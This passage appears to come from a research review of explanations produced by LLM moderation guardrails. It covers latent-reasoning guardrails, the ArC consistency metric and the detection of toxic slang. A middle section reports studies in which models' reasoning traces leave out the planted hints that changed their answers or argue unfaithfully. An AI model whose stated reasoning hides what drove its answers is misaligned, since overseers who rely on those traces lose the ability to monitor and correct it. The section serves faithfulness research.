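Na suggests that a guardrail could label inputs without a trace and write an explanation only when someone needs one. LR-GUARD, from the team that built ARBITER, works this way (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). It replaces ARBITER's written arguments with 32 special tokens placed after the user's prompt. Eight stand for the safe hypothesis, eight for the unsafe one and sixteen for the deliberation.

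The model processes all 32 tokens together and writes no reasoning. Training pulls its hidden states at these tokens towards ARBITER's hidden states for the corresponding pieces of text. If someone asks for the reasoning, a separate set of added parameters generates it from the stored states. The model has already given its label by then, so the text cannot affect the decision.

Handling one prompt at a time, LR-GUARD took 0.51 seconds, or 2.80 with a reconstructed trace, while ARBITER took 9.82. On the datasets the two systems were trained on, LR-GUARD had the higher F1 score in two of three cases. Written reasoning was again unnecessary for accuracy when the model ran, although ARBITER's written reasoning had shaped LR-GUARD's training.

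The reconstructed trace might still describe how the model chose its label. Islam and colleagues first tested whether the 32 tokens matter by replacing their hidden states with states from another prompt of similar length. States from a prompt with the same correct label raised the model's confidence in that label on average, and states from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. The hidden states therefore influence the decision. Changing them and observing the effect gives stronger evidence of this than a probe could.

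They then asked one annotator to compare 100 reconstructed traces with ARBITER's originals.

| Check | Traces that passed |
|---|---|
| The safe hypothesis keeps its meaning | 89 |
| The unsafe hypothesis keeps its meaning | 95 |
| The deliberation keeps its meaning | 84 |
| All three keep their meaning | 72 |
| The deliberation agrees with LR-GUARD's label | 85 |

Most of these checks measure how closely the reconstruction resembles the output of a different model, ARBITER. A perfect reconstruction would show an auditor ARBITER's argument, which may not reflect how LR-GUARD reached its label. The part that writes the trace also has access to the user's prompt, so it could produce a plausible argument while making little use of the 32 tokens. Islam and colleagues could test this by swapping the hidden states again and checking whether the reconstructed argument changes along with the label.

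### Planted hints and other tests of reasoning models

Most hint tests use general questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biases, such as a suggested answer, to prompts. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

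Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. The share of traces that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average was 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. Keywords that signal acknowledgement appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a platform that showed people only the final explanation would hide most acknowledgements. Three scoring methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

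The location of a hint also affects faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, hints about a user's preferences, such as their political leanings. The hint was either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from something like emails. Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer.

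Every model did this less often when the clue came from a tool instead of the user's message, and when the model had to infer the preference. The drop from user message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A moderation system that retrieves an account's past posts would also supply clues through a tool, so its traces might omit their influence. Gema and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't show whether the trace caused the answer, since a trace can mention a clue without affecting the answer.

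Traces can be unfaithful without any planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the hemispheres to argue that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina. It then argued that the salt flat is not south of the river either, because places on different continents can't be meaningfully compared. The researchers counted pairs where a model systematically favoured one answer in this way:

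| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Rewording a question may also change which facts a model recalls, so some of these pairs may not be evidence of unfaithful reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better on this test than on the hint tests, which shows that a faithfulness rate depends heavily on the test used.

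A model can give a correct answer with an unfaithful reasoning trace. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts examined over 1,000 traces. They judged 185 of the 790 traces that led to a correct answer to be unfaithful. They worked from the text, so they could spot skipped steps and contradictions but might miss a coherent justification of an answer already chosen.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer more favourable evidence. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with a similar input. They had other models predict the answers of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, with and without an explanation of an earlier answer. If A is the accuracy of these predictions, the score is:

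gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

Explanations cut the predicting models' error rate by 11% to 37%. Raising accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, would cut it by 30%. The researchers reached the same conclusion with reasoning traces. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all the predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it would avoid taking active measures, then chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

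Newer models are not necessarily more faithful. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest its traces are less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic's internal tests indicate improvement in its more powerful models. As of October 2026, no leading developer had published results from a full set of faithfulness tests, so their models are difficult to compare.

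### From chatbot traffic to social media posts

Guardrail benchmarks consist mainly of requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. A request for help with a crime often states the harmful aim, while a toxic post may depend on slang, irony or a shared stereotype. Na acknowledges that current guardrail benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. The four tests would work equally well on posts, but the result for Llama might not hold for indirectly hostile posts.

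Some researchers expect traces to help with such posts. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) argues that reasoning before the label significantly improves the detection of implicit hate. *SoftHateBench* (2026), which tests models on statements that seem reasonable but imply something hostile, gives a reason to think so. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 23.0% to 92.4% when the researchers added the unstated premise that links a statement to its hostile conclusion, so the model could evidently recognise the hostility once it had that premise.

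However, the benchmark supplied the premise, which may have given the model information it lacked. A trace written by the model can only use what the model has already learned, so it can't reliably supply the meaning of slang the model doesn't know.

Sometimes a model returns no written reasoning to test. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) asked GPT-5 whether the comment "Stop confusing liberals with facts" was toxic and told it to answer only yes or no. The response contained no reasoning, even though the researchers had switched reasoning on and requested a detailed summary of it.

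## Consistency tested by questioning the stated reasons

A researcher can also question the model about the reasons it gave, without altering the post or the reasoning trace. If a model labels a post toxic and lists its reasons, its later answers should confirm that those reasons justify the label. Mothilal and colleagues based a test of toxicity explanations, Argument-Based Consistency (ArC), on this idea.

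### An explanation as an argument

ArC treats the label as the conclusion of an argument and the reasons as its support. Its standards come from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in everyday language. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed that a good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Philosophers have criticised all three criteria. Blair concludes in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that they still have a place, but in "much-modified roles".

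ArC tests relevance and sufficiency but not acceptability. Mothilal and colleagues assume that some audience would accept the reasons. A model that explains the Android post as an insult to phone owners could therefore score well on ArC if it stayed consistent with that explanation.

A 2025 version of the paper, *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, called the same criterion "human-aligned faithfulness". It compared a model's explanation with the one a rational person would give under ideal conditions, such as complete knowledge of the text. No people took part, so the results could not show that the scores agree with human judgement. The comparison also did not test whether the explanation was faithful to the process that produced the label. The new name drops both claims and refers only to consistency. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations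 using Perturbation Strength* (2026) points out that a model can be consistent without being faithful.

### Three stages of questions

In the "justify" stage, the model decides whether a post is toxic and lists its reasons. The prompt requires them to be "non-redundant and jointly sufficient". For the Android post, a model might answer "toxic" and give two reasons:

1. "Android people" is slang for people of low status.
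2. The writer refuses to talk to such people.

In the "uphold reasons" stage, the model receives the post, its label and the whole list of reasons. It then answers two questions in separate prompts: whether justifying the label requires any additional reason based solely on the text, and whether it requires any based on information from outside the text. The model should answer no to both, since it was supposed to give a sufficient list at the start.

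The "uphold stance" stage tests individual reasons, and the test depends on the model's label. If the model labeled the post toxic, it receives one reason at a time and should answer that no other is required. If it labeled the post non-toxic, it receives the list with one reason missing and should answer that another is needed. Suppose a model labels "I've always been an Android person" non-toxic because the writer is describing their own phone and the sentence attacks nobody. When it receives only the reason about the phone, it should answer that it needs another, ideally the one about attacking nobody.

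The model answers every prompt in a new session, and the later prompts don't mention that it wrote the reasons itself. ArC therefore tests how the model judges an argument rather than whether it defends a position it remembers taking. The later prompts also state the label as a fact, so the model never gets a chance to change it. Asking the same questions about another model's reasons would show whether a model treats its own differently.

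### From token probabilities to scores

ArC turns the answers into six scores.

| Metric | Stage | What it measures | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | Justify | How confidently the model wrote its reasons and how closely they relate to the post | High |
| Diversity in support | Justify | How much the reasons differ from one another, with more weight on confident ones | High |
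| Unused internal information | Uphold reasons | How confident and new the reasons are that the model adds from the post | Low |
| Unused external information | Uphold reasons | The same for reasons that the model adds from outside the post | Low |
| Reason sufficiency | Uphold stance | Whether the model accepts one reason as enough for "toxic" and adds nothing new | High |
| Reason necessity | Uphold stance | Whether the model notices that a reason for "not toxic" is missing and restores it | High |

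All six use the model's confidence in what it wrote. The surprisal of a token with probability p is −log p, the same quantity as its loss in fine-tuning. Mothilal and colleagues give each token a weight w according to how much the meaning of the sentence changes without it, as judged by a separate language model. The weights add up to 1. For a reason with n tokens:

U = w₁(−log p₁) + w₂(−log p₂) + … + wₙ(−log pₙ)

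C = exp(−U)

C is the confidence, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model's reason is "mocks poor people", and each word is one token:

| Token | Surprisal | Weight | Surprisal × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| mocks | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| poor | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| people | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

U is 0.48, so C is about 0.62. With equal weights, C would be 0.72. The weighting lowers C because the model's confidence was lowest for "poor", the word that contributes most to the meaning.

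Strength of support is 0.8C + 0.2g, where C is this confidence and g is the similarity between the reason and the post. If g is 0.5, the reason scores about 0.60. An explanation's score is the average over its reasons.

The weighting comes from *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which used it to try to detect a model's wrong answers to questions. Weighting the tokens raised the average score only slightly, from 0.675 with a plain sum of surprisals to 0.678. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every correct answer ranks as more certain than every wrong one. A method that compared several answers to the same question reached 0.727, but ArC uses only one answer.

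Reason sufficiency has a different formula:

reason sufficiency = v × C(answer) × (1 − I)

Here, I measures how confident the model is in any reasons it adds and how new those reasons are. The factor v is 1 if the model accepts the single reason as enough, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it rejects it. With a confidence of 0.8 and an I of 0.5, the score is 0.40 if the model accepts the reason and 0.04 if it rejects it. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the values the researchers chose for v.

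Reason necessity, by contrast, is high when the model confidently answers that another reason is needed and then supplies one similar to the removed reason.

### What four models did

Mothilal and colleagues tested three of Meta's Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral's Ministral-8B. They took 1,024 texts from each of five datasets. HateXplain and Civil Comments contain posts and comments written by people, while RealToxicityPrompts, Implicit Toxicity and ToxiGen contain text that is partly or wholly machine-written. Most of the selected texts were toxic.

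The models did best at the justify stage, where strength of support averaged 0.70 for Llama-70B, 0.60 for Llama-3B, 0.56 for Llama-8B and 0.55 for Ministral. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the explanations were highly plausible, but nobody rated them, and a model can write an unconvincing reason with high confidence.

The later stages separated the models much more. The percentages below are ranges across the five datasets, and the scores are averages.

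| Model | Accepted the whole list as enough | Accepted one reason as enough for "toxic" | Gave an irrelevant answer about one reason for "toxic" | Reason sufficiency | Reason necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 13% to 45% | 1% to 3% | 60% to 75% | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Llama-8B | 34% to 67% | 73% to 81% | 0% to 1% | 0.363 | 0.108 |
| Llama-70B | 89% to 98% | 8% to 30% | 0% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
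| Ministral-8B | 0% | 0% | 51% to 61% | 0.036 | 0.297 |

Llama-70B's answers supported its full list of reasons on more than 90% of texts in nearly every test, but they usually rejected single reasons. The model also has the worst averages for unused information, even though these metrics are supposed to reward support for the full list. ArC averages them only over the texts for which a model adds reasons. Llama-70B seldom added any, and on RealToxicityPrompts its average for unused internal information covers only 12 of 1,024 texts.

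Llama-8B usually rated a single reason as sufficient but often gave more anyway. Similarly, it rated roughly half of the full lists as complete, yet added reasons at least 80% of the time.

Llama-3B and Ministral often failed to answer the question. In one case, Ministral was asked whether a list of reasons for "not toxic" needed another, and it responded that the text was not toxic and added a fourth reason. When it did answer, it almost always answered that more reasons were needed, whatever the label. This pattern gave it the highest score for necessity and the lowest for sufficiency, so neither score is good evidence that it could distinguish the two.

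The necessity scores are also based on few texts, because the models classified so few as non-toxic. On HateXplain, Llama-8B's score comes from ten texts and Ministral's from two.

### Is one reason always enough?

ArC's most disputable premise is that each reason given for labeling a post toxic should be enough to justify the label on its own. Mothilal and colleagues defend this premise as cautious, because if swearing and discrimination justified the label only when they occurred together, a platform would have to accept posts that contained just one of them.

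Some reasons are sufficient on their own, such as "The writer threatens to kill the reader." Others are sufficient only in combination, like "lower our standards" and "women" in the sentence about hiring. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example, "I hate women". The word "women" is necessary for a hate speech label, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but the word alone is not sufficient. The paper tests necessity and sufficiency by editing the text, whereas ArC prompts the model for a judgment.

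The same can happen with whole reasons. A model might explain "I hate women" by saying that it expresses hatred and that it is about women. Each statement is true of many harmless sentences, and only the combination describes hate speech. A model would also be right to reject either reason for the Android post as insufficient on its own. Someone who writes "I'm broke, so I'm one of the Android people" uses the slang without attacking anybody, and "The writer refuses to talk to such people" means little until the reader knows who such people are.

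Philosophers call this kind of support linked. In *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014), Hitchcock contrasts it with convergent support, in which each reason counts independently. An independent reason may still not be enough on its own. Hitchcock quotes Trudy Govier on arguments whose premises are "separately and non-conclusively relevant", and gives the example of a case against capital punishment that combines four objections. Similarly, a moderator might find a comment slightly insulting, slightly threatening and part of a quarrel that has gone on for days, and call it toxic only because of all three.

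The premise is harder to defend because ArC's own first prompt requires reasons that are non-redundant and jointly sufficient. If each reason were enough alone, all but one would be redundant. Mothilal and colleagues mean only that the reasons should not repeat one another, but the prompt doesn't explain this. A model that followed the instruction strictly would accept its full list and reject each reason alone. Llama-70B mostly did this, and ArC gave it a low score.

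The metric can also give a high score to a bad reason if the model endorses it. In one comment from Civil Comments, the writer calls the businessman Eddie Lampert a "bastard" who should be "drawn and quartered", and complains that their spouse will lose a pension. Llama-8B gave the insult and the violent expression as its first reason, but later rejected that reason as insufficient, and it scored 0.04. Its third reason was that the lost pension can evoke frustration and that the tone is critical of Lampert. The model accepted this much weaker reason as sufficient, and it scored 0.80. The model was clearly inconsistent, but a person would probably have ranked the two reasons the other way round.

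### Is every reason for "not toxic" needed?

Mothilal and colleagues reverse the standard for harmless posts. A post is non-toxic only if nothing in it is toxic, so each reason should rule out a different problem. If a model leaves out "It contains no threat", it has not shown that the post is free of threats.

By that standard, however, a complete explanation would have to rule out every possible kind of toxicity, which no short list can do. Balkır and colleagues chose not to explain non-hateful labels because it is hard to say why "I would like some coffee" is not hate speech. People mostly ask for explanations of things that surprise them. When a harmless post does need explaining, one good reason may be enough. For example, a reader worried about the slang meaning of "Android" only needs to know that the post uses it to refer to a phone.

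Reasons can also overlap. Ministral labelled as non-toxic a text that called the idea of science as a male endeavour "scientifically sound". Its reasons included that the text attacks nobody personally and that it does not promote harmful behaviour. Removing either reason leaves most of the argument in place, so a model could sensibly answer that nothing is missing. Many readers would also dispute the label, but ArC does not check whether labels are correct.

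The design also confounds the label with the number of reasons shown. The model is given one reason for toxic posts and all but one for non-toxic posts. Llama-70B's output usually indicated that more reasons were needed when it was given only one, but identified a gap in only 1% to 9% of the lists for non-toxic posts. The model may not distinguish between the kinds of support the two labels need, or it may be more likely to accept longer lists. Running both versions of the test for both labels would help distinguish these explanations.

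### Does low confidence mean poor reasoning?

Mothilal and colleagues interpret uncertainty in a model's replies as a gap in its understanding of the instructions and of the reasoning they call for. But a model can also be uncertain about wording. Suppose "poor", "low-status", "unfashionable" and "broke" fit equally well in the reason "mocks … people", and the model gives each a probability of 0.25. The surprisal of whichever word it writes is then about 1.39 instead of 0.7, and the confidence of the reason falls from 0.62 to 0.41, even though the model may be no less certain about the meaning. Giving important words more weight makes this problem worse when those words have the most alternatives.

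Strength of support could favour a generic reason over an informative one. A model can probably write "perpetuates harmful stereotypes" about many posts with little uncertainty, while a correct definition of unusual slang needs less predictable words. The similarity term hardly corrects for this, because its weight is only 0.2 and a definition of slang may share little with the wording of the post.

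The prompts may also cause some of the low scores. The question "Is any additional reason required to justify why the text is toxic?" is odd when the prompt already labels the text as toxic, and a model may interpret it as a request to strengthen the case. Mothilal and colleagues suggest that Llama-8B failed to distinguish strengthening a justification from establishing one when it rejected its first reason about the Lampert comment.

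In another example, a text claims that Muslims have no right to freedom of religion, "just like the religion of satanists or nazis". When Llama-8B was given only the reason that this denies a whole group a basic human right, it answered that another reason was needed and cited the comparison with Nazis. ArC counts this as inconsistent, although the extra reason is relevant and would improve the explanation. A plainer question, such as "Would this reason be enough if it were the only one?", might have produced a different answer.

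Some inconsistency may also be due to chance. The models generated their answers by random sampling, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can explain the same input differently between runs. Mothilal and colleagues assume that the overall argument would stay the same. Repeating each question several times would show how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

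### Missing checks and older models

Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no benchmark for judging whether ArC measures what it should. They tested how the scores respond when reasons are deliberately corrupted, using Llama-70B on Implicit Toxicity. Swapping reasons between texts lowered strength of support by 17%, but they also halved the confidence of the swapped reasons, which caused part of the fall. Reason necessity fell by 19% when they replaced a quarter of the reasons the model had added to an incomplete list with unrelated ones. These checks show that the formulas respond as intended. Researchers would have to compare the scores with people's judgements of the same arguments to learn whether a high score means a better explanation.

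They also note that the scores depend on a language model's estimates of similarity, which may be less reliable for implicit toxicity. ArC also needs the probabilities of the tokens a model generates, so researchers can't apply it to commercial models that don't provide them.

All four models date from the second half of 2024, and three of them have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Llama-70B gave no irrelevant answers, so these may be mainly a weakness of small models. Its low scores on single reasons are harder to extrapolate to more capable models, because the scores depend on a premise that such models might have good grounds to reject. Mayne and colleagues, who tested whether explanations help to predict a model's behaviour, suggest that weak models explain themselves less faithfully, but that faithfulness no longer tracks size above a modest level of capability. The code and data for *ArC*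 (2026) are public, so researchers could put the same questions, or better-worded ones, to newer open models.

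## Slang and new words the model does not know

A model's explanations can be consistent, and even describe accurately how it chose a label, when the model has misinterpreted a word in the post. The risk is greatest with neologisms, which include both new words and old words with new meanings.

### Why new words are hard

An LLM learns its vocabulary from text collected up to a cutoff date. For Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-7B, that date is October 2023. "Spring mountain philosophy", a Chinese phrase that mocks people who scheme against the common good, comes from a televised gala in February 2024. When Cui and colleagues gave the model a toxic sentence containing the phrase, it made up a meaning and labelled the sentence safe.

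Models can also fail to define words that appeared before their training cutoffs. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) asked 21 models to define Korean neologisms and counted "don't know" as wrong. The 13 commercial models correctly defined an average of 34.7% of the words that appeared before their cutoffs and 11.1% of those that appeared after. In a year-by-year analysis of five models, each correctly defined only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. Models seem to learn a word reliably only after it has been in use for several years.

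Everyday slang was the hardest kind because about half of it consists of blends and abbreviations. For example, the Korean word for a sudden awkward silence keeps one syllable from each of three words, so a model that was not trained on it has few clues to its meaning. Some definitions were wrong because the model split a word into plausible but incorrect parts.

An old word with a new sense causes a different problem, because the model has already learned another meaning for it. KoAGE leaves such words out, since new senses are hard to date. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes 850 of them among its 4,759 Chinese neologisms. One is "fish farming", which can mean keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 correctly defined 54.9% of these words. When given four sentences containing the same word, it picked the one that used the new sense 96.5% of the time. A model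 can therefore detect that "fish farming" does not refer to fish in a given sentence without being able to define the phrase.

Kim and colleagues found something similar when they blanked out a neologism in a sentence and offered four words to fill the gap. Commercial models chose the right word 85.9% of the time even when they could not define it. Context is often enough to make the right choice, so a classifier may also choose the right toxicity label without being able to define the slang.

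### Labels and glosses can fail separately

A label and a gloss can each be right or wrong, which gives four possible results for the Android post.

| Label | Gloss | What the model might write | How an accuracy score counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Toxic. "Android" is slang for a low-status person, and the writer refuses to talk to such people. | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | Toxic. The post insults people who own Android phones. | Correct |
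| Wrong | Right | Not toxic. "Android" is slang for a low-status person, but the writer is only declining a conversation. | Error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not toxic. The writer doesn't want to discuss phones. | Error |

Accuracy measures only whether the label is right, so it misses cases where a model labels a post correctly but explains the slang wrongly. It also counts together two kinds of error that need different remedies. A model needs a definition if it misreads the post as being about phones, but it needs better judgement or a clearer policy if it interprets the slang correctly and still labels the post harmless.

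Cui and colleagues give examples where a model interprets slang correctly but assigns the wrong label. One model identified "little fairy" as an insult to women but labelled the sentence safe because the surrounding words were cute and playful. It also correctly interpreted "calcium tablets" as gay films, which sounds similar in Chinese, and again answered "safe". They count this as an error because distributing such films is illegal. Under a definition of toxicity based on abuse and hate, "safe" would be correct, so this failure comes from the labelling policy rather than from misinterpreting the slang.

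### SeTox and its lexicon

That model, SeTox, searches the web for an unfamiliar term before it judges a sentence. To build it, Cui and colleagues first compiled a list of toxic neologisms. They took candidates from online slang dictionaries, earlier datasets of toxic Chinese, and comments on the social network Weibo, where a small language model picked out suspicious terms.

They wanted to include a term only if its harmful meaning had become common knowledge, which they call consensus. For each candidate, they gave the top nine Google results to Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, which decided whether the results showed a derogatory, sexual, criminal, immoral or politically sensitive use. If they did, the model also wrote the rest of the lexicon entry, including the old and new meanings, how the meaning had changed and an example sentence. Human annotators checked the entries in two rounds,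 corrected mistakes and discussed disputed terms. The final lexicon has 974 terms.

Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,595 sentences, about half of them toxic. These include 484 sentences with toxic neologisms and 511 with harmless ones, such as "yyds", an abbreviation for "forever the best". For each of these, the training data contains a term to look up, the search results, the label and an explanation. Qwen3-Max wrote the explanations after seeing the labels, so SeTox, like many of the systems described earlier, learned from explanations written to justify a known label.

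For the Android post, SeTox should work like this:

1. It picks out "Android" as a term that may have an unusual meaning here.
2. It sends the term to Google.
3. The software adds the search results to the text that the model continues.
4. The model writes a label and an explanation based on the results and the rest of the sentence.

If no term looks unusual, the model can skip the search. When it does search, it has to choose the right term to look up. SeTox selected exactly the right term in 74.7% of cases and a longer phrase containing it in another 16.2%. In one failure, it joined half of a swear word to the next word, searched for the meaningless combination and missed the insult.

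The test set has 624 sentences with neologisms, 490 toxic and 134 harmless. Cui and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B, before any training, to define each term in isolation, and human annotators judged whether its definition matched the new meaning. The last column below covers only the toxic sentences whose term the model failed to define correctly.

| System | Toxic sentences detected | Detected when Qwen2.5-7B could not define the term |
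|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 62.1% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| SeTox (7 billion parameters) | 92.9% | 94.1% |

Perspective API's score shows how poorly an older classifier handles harmless-looking words, but it is a weak standard for current systems. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe platforms turning to LLMs as Perspective API closes. Some newer safety models also did badly. Meta's guardrail Llama Guard 3 labelled 25.0% of the 624 sentences correctly, compared with 21.5% for a system that labels every sentence harmless.

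SeTox detected only five more toxic sentences than Gemini, out of 490. SeTox's accuracy on the full test set varied by about seven sentences over three runs, so the two systems are effectively tied, which is still impressive for such a small model. The published scores imply only two false alarms for SeTox, four for Gemini and none for GPT-4o. On toxic and harmless sentences without neologisms, SeTox did no better than the model it started from.

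### The same model without search

Cui and colleagues also trained a version of SeTox that could not search. It detected 87.6% of the toxic sentences, compared with 92.9% for the version that could. Most of the loss came from terms that the original Qwen2.5-7B could not define, where detection fell from 94.1% to 85.2%. For terms it could define, detection fell only from 91.7% to 90.7%.

Overall, training without search raised detection by about 26 percentage points, and search added another 5. Before training, the same model had caught only 52.4% of the toxic sentences with terms it could not define. It probably did not learn the test terms during training. The training set has 484 toxic neologism sentences and the test set has 490, which add up to 974, the size of the lexicon. This suggests that each term appears in only one of the two sets. The model must have learned something more general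 about what such sentences look like.

Cui and colleagues suggest that this version of the model had partly learned to infer toxic meanings because its training explanations drew on search results, and that doing so usually produces incorrect explanations. It took "ice deep underground" to mean emotionally cold instead of mentally ill in a sentence that reads roughly, "This move is really ice deep underground, I give up." A reader who has never seen the phrase can tell from the rest of the sentence that it is probably an insult. The model seems to have done the same and then guessed the insult's meaning from the literal image of ice.

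The model may also have learned to recognise the sentence pattern. Cui and colleagues publish the prompt they used to generate example sentences with Qwen3-Max, and its first sample is roughly "This move is really big smart, I really don't know what to say." If many of the generated sentences follow this pattern, a model trained on some of them could recognise others without understanding the new term.

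The untrained Qwen2.5-7B made a similar mistake with "seriously ill", which is slang for behaving irrationally. It correctly labelled the sentence unsafe but explained that the phrase referred to poor physical health.

Cui and colleagues present these misreadings as individual cases and do not count them. Their only indication of how often the version without search explained a term wrongly is the word "usually." The nearest figure is for the untrained model. The published rates imply that about 236 of the 490 toxic sentences contained a term this model could not define. It still flagged about 124 of those, which make up about four in ten of the toxic sentences it caught. This share shows how much of a detection score can come from sentences containing a term the model could not reliably define beforehand. It is not a misreading rate, because the model may have worked out some of the meanings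 once it saw the whole sentence.

Human annotators judged the labels and explanations that the full version of SeTox gave for 100 sentences, half of them toxic, and approved 92%. Cui and colleagues call this a test of faithful explanations, but the annotators were checking whether the output reflected what the term meant in context, so they were judging the accuracy of the gloss. SeTox's detection and false-alarm rates suggest that about 96 of the labels were right, so perhaps four sentences had a right label but a poor explanation. Cui and colleagues do not report the same check for the version without search, which would have shown how much search improves the glosses.

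Search had only a small effect on the labels, so SeTox would probably have given most of these sentences the same label without it. An explanation that includes a correct definition may therefore be unfaithful, because the definition may have had no effect on the label. A researcher could test this by replacing the search results with a harmless meaning and seeing whether the label changes.

### Search on both sides of the test

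SeTox used Google to find the meanings of terms, and Google also helped to define the right answers in this test. A term entered the lexicon only if its harmful meaning appeared in the first nine results, so the test excludes every term whose harmful meaning a search would have missed. The results show that SeTox can use a definition that is available online, but not how often one would be available for a term that a small forum coined last week.

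The design is defensible. A word becomes an insult because people use it as one, so public usage is the natural evidence, and a stricter rule for inclusion avoids labeling ordinary words as toxic because of one odd post. Human annotators also reviewed the decisions. But a test of retrieval needs at least some terms whose meanings came from another source, such as interviews with the people who use them.

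Cui and colleagues compared SeTox with other models that could not search. The comparison supports their claim that a small model with search can match a much larger one without it, but it doesn't show whether a developer would do better to train a small model to search or to give Gemini a search tool.

Qwen3-Max determined which terms were toxic, drafted their definitions, and wrote the example sentences and training explanations. It was also one of the systems compared, and SeTox itself started from another Qwen model. Gemini scored higher, so the test probably does not simply favor Qwen models. The more serious concern is that the sentences are not real posts. Qwen3-Max was prompted to express the toxic meaning only through the chosen term and to avoid other hostile words or a hostile tone. Real posts often contain such clues, which should make them easier to label, but they are also more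 varied, so a model could not rely on a familiar sentence pattern.

The harmless sentences are another weak point. All 134 use neologisms in benign senses, but Cui and colleagues don't say how many of those terms can also be insults. "Yyds" is always praise, so a sentence containing it doesn't test whether a model can tell an insult from an innocent use of the same word. The paper does include one sentence for which SeTox mentions the insulting sense of "Android" but correctly rules it out. A moderation system would need to do this reliably to avoid removing harmless posts about phones.

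### Working out a meaning from posts

A model without search may still infer a term's meaning from how people use it. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, collected 1,127 Chinese buzzwords with about 31 real posts for each. One is "gutlessness fee", which people use to complain that their pay doesn't make up for what they put into a job. Models had to define each term from the posts, and a version of GPT-4 scored the definitions for accuracy from 1 to 5.

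GPT-4o averaged 2.05 without posts and 2.50 with them. Huang and colleagues then had it draft definitions from six angles, such as the speaker's intention and the surrounding words, and combine the drafts. This raised the score to 3.04, still only the middle of the scale.

Some of these scores may reflect memory, since a model could have learned a buzzword during training. Huang and colleagues could not reliably date the terms, so they asked each model to define every term without showing it any posts, and treated the ones it failed on as unseen. With the six-angle method, GPT-4o scored 3.75 on terms it already knew and 2.71 on unseen ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that models depend too much on prior exposure and are poor at inferring new meanings.

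The control is useful, but it treats a term as unseen if the model failed to define it. The unseen group therefore includes terms that are hard for other reasons, such as obscure puns, and some of the drop would probably occur even if the model had seen every term. KoAGE avoids this problem by grouping words by when they appeared. When Kim and colleagues gave commercial models one sentence using each word, the models correctly defined 51.7% of the words from before their training cutoffs and 31.2% of those from after. Prior exposure clearly helps, even when the model is given an example.

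Seeing more example sentences can help models define unfamiliar terms. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 on 1,058 terms that all three had failed to define. The models correctly defined 37% to 50% of the terms with one example sentence and 53% to 67% with three. But an LLM wrote these sentences after seeing the definitions, so they may reveal more about a term's meaning than ordinary posts do. One real post in the buzzword dataset, for example, only asks what the "gutlessness fee" is. A moderation model often has only the post it is judging, which may be just as uninformative.

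### Choosing between known meanings

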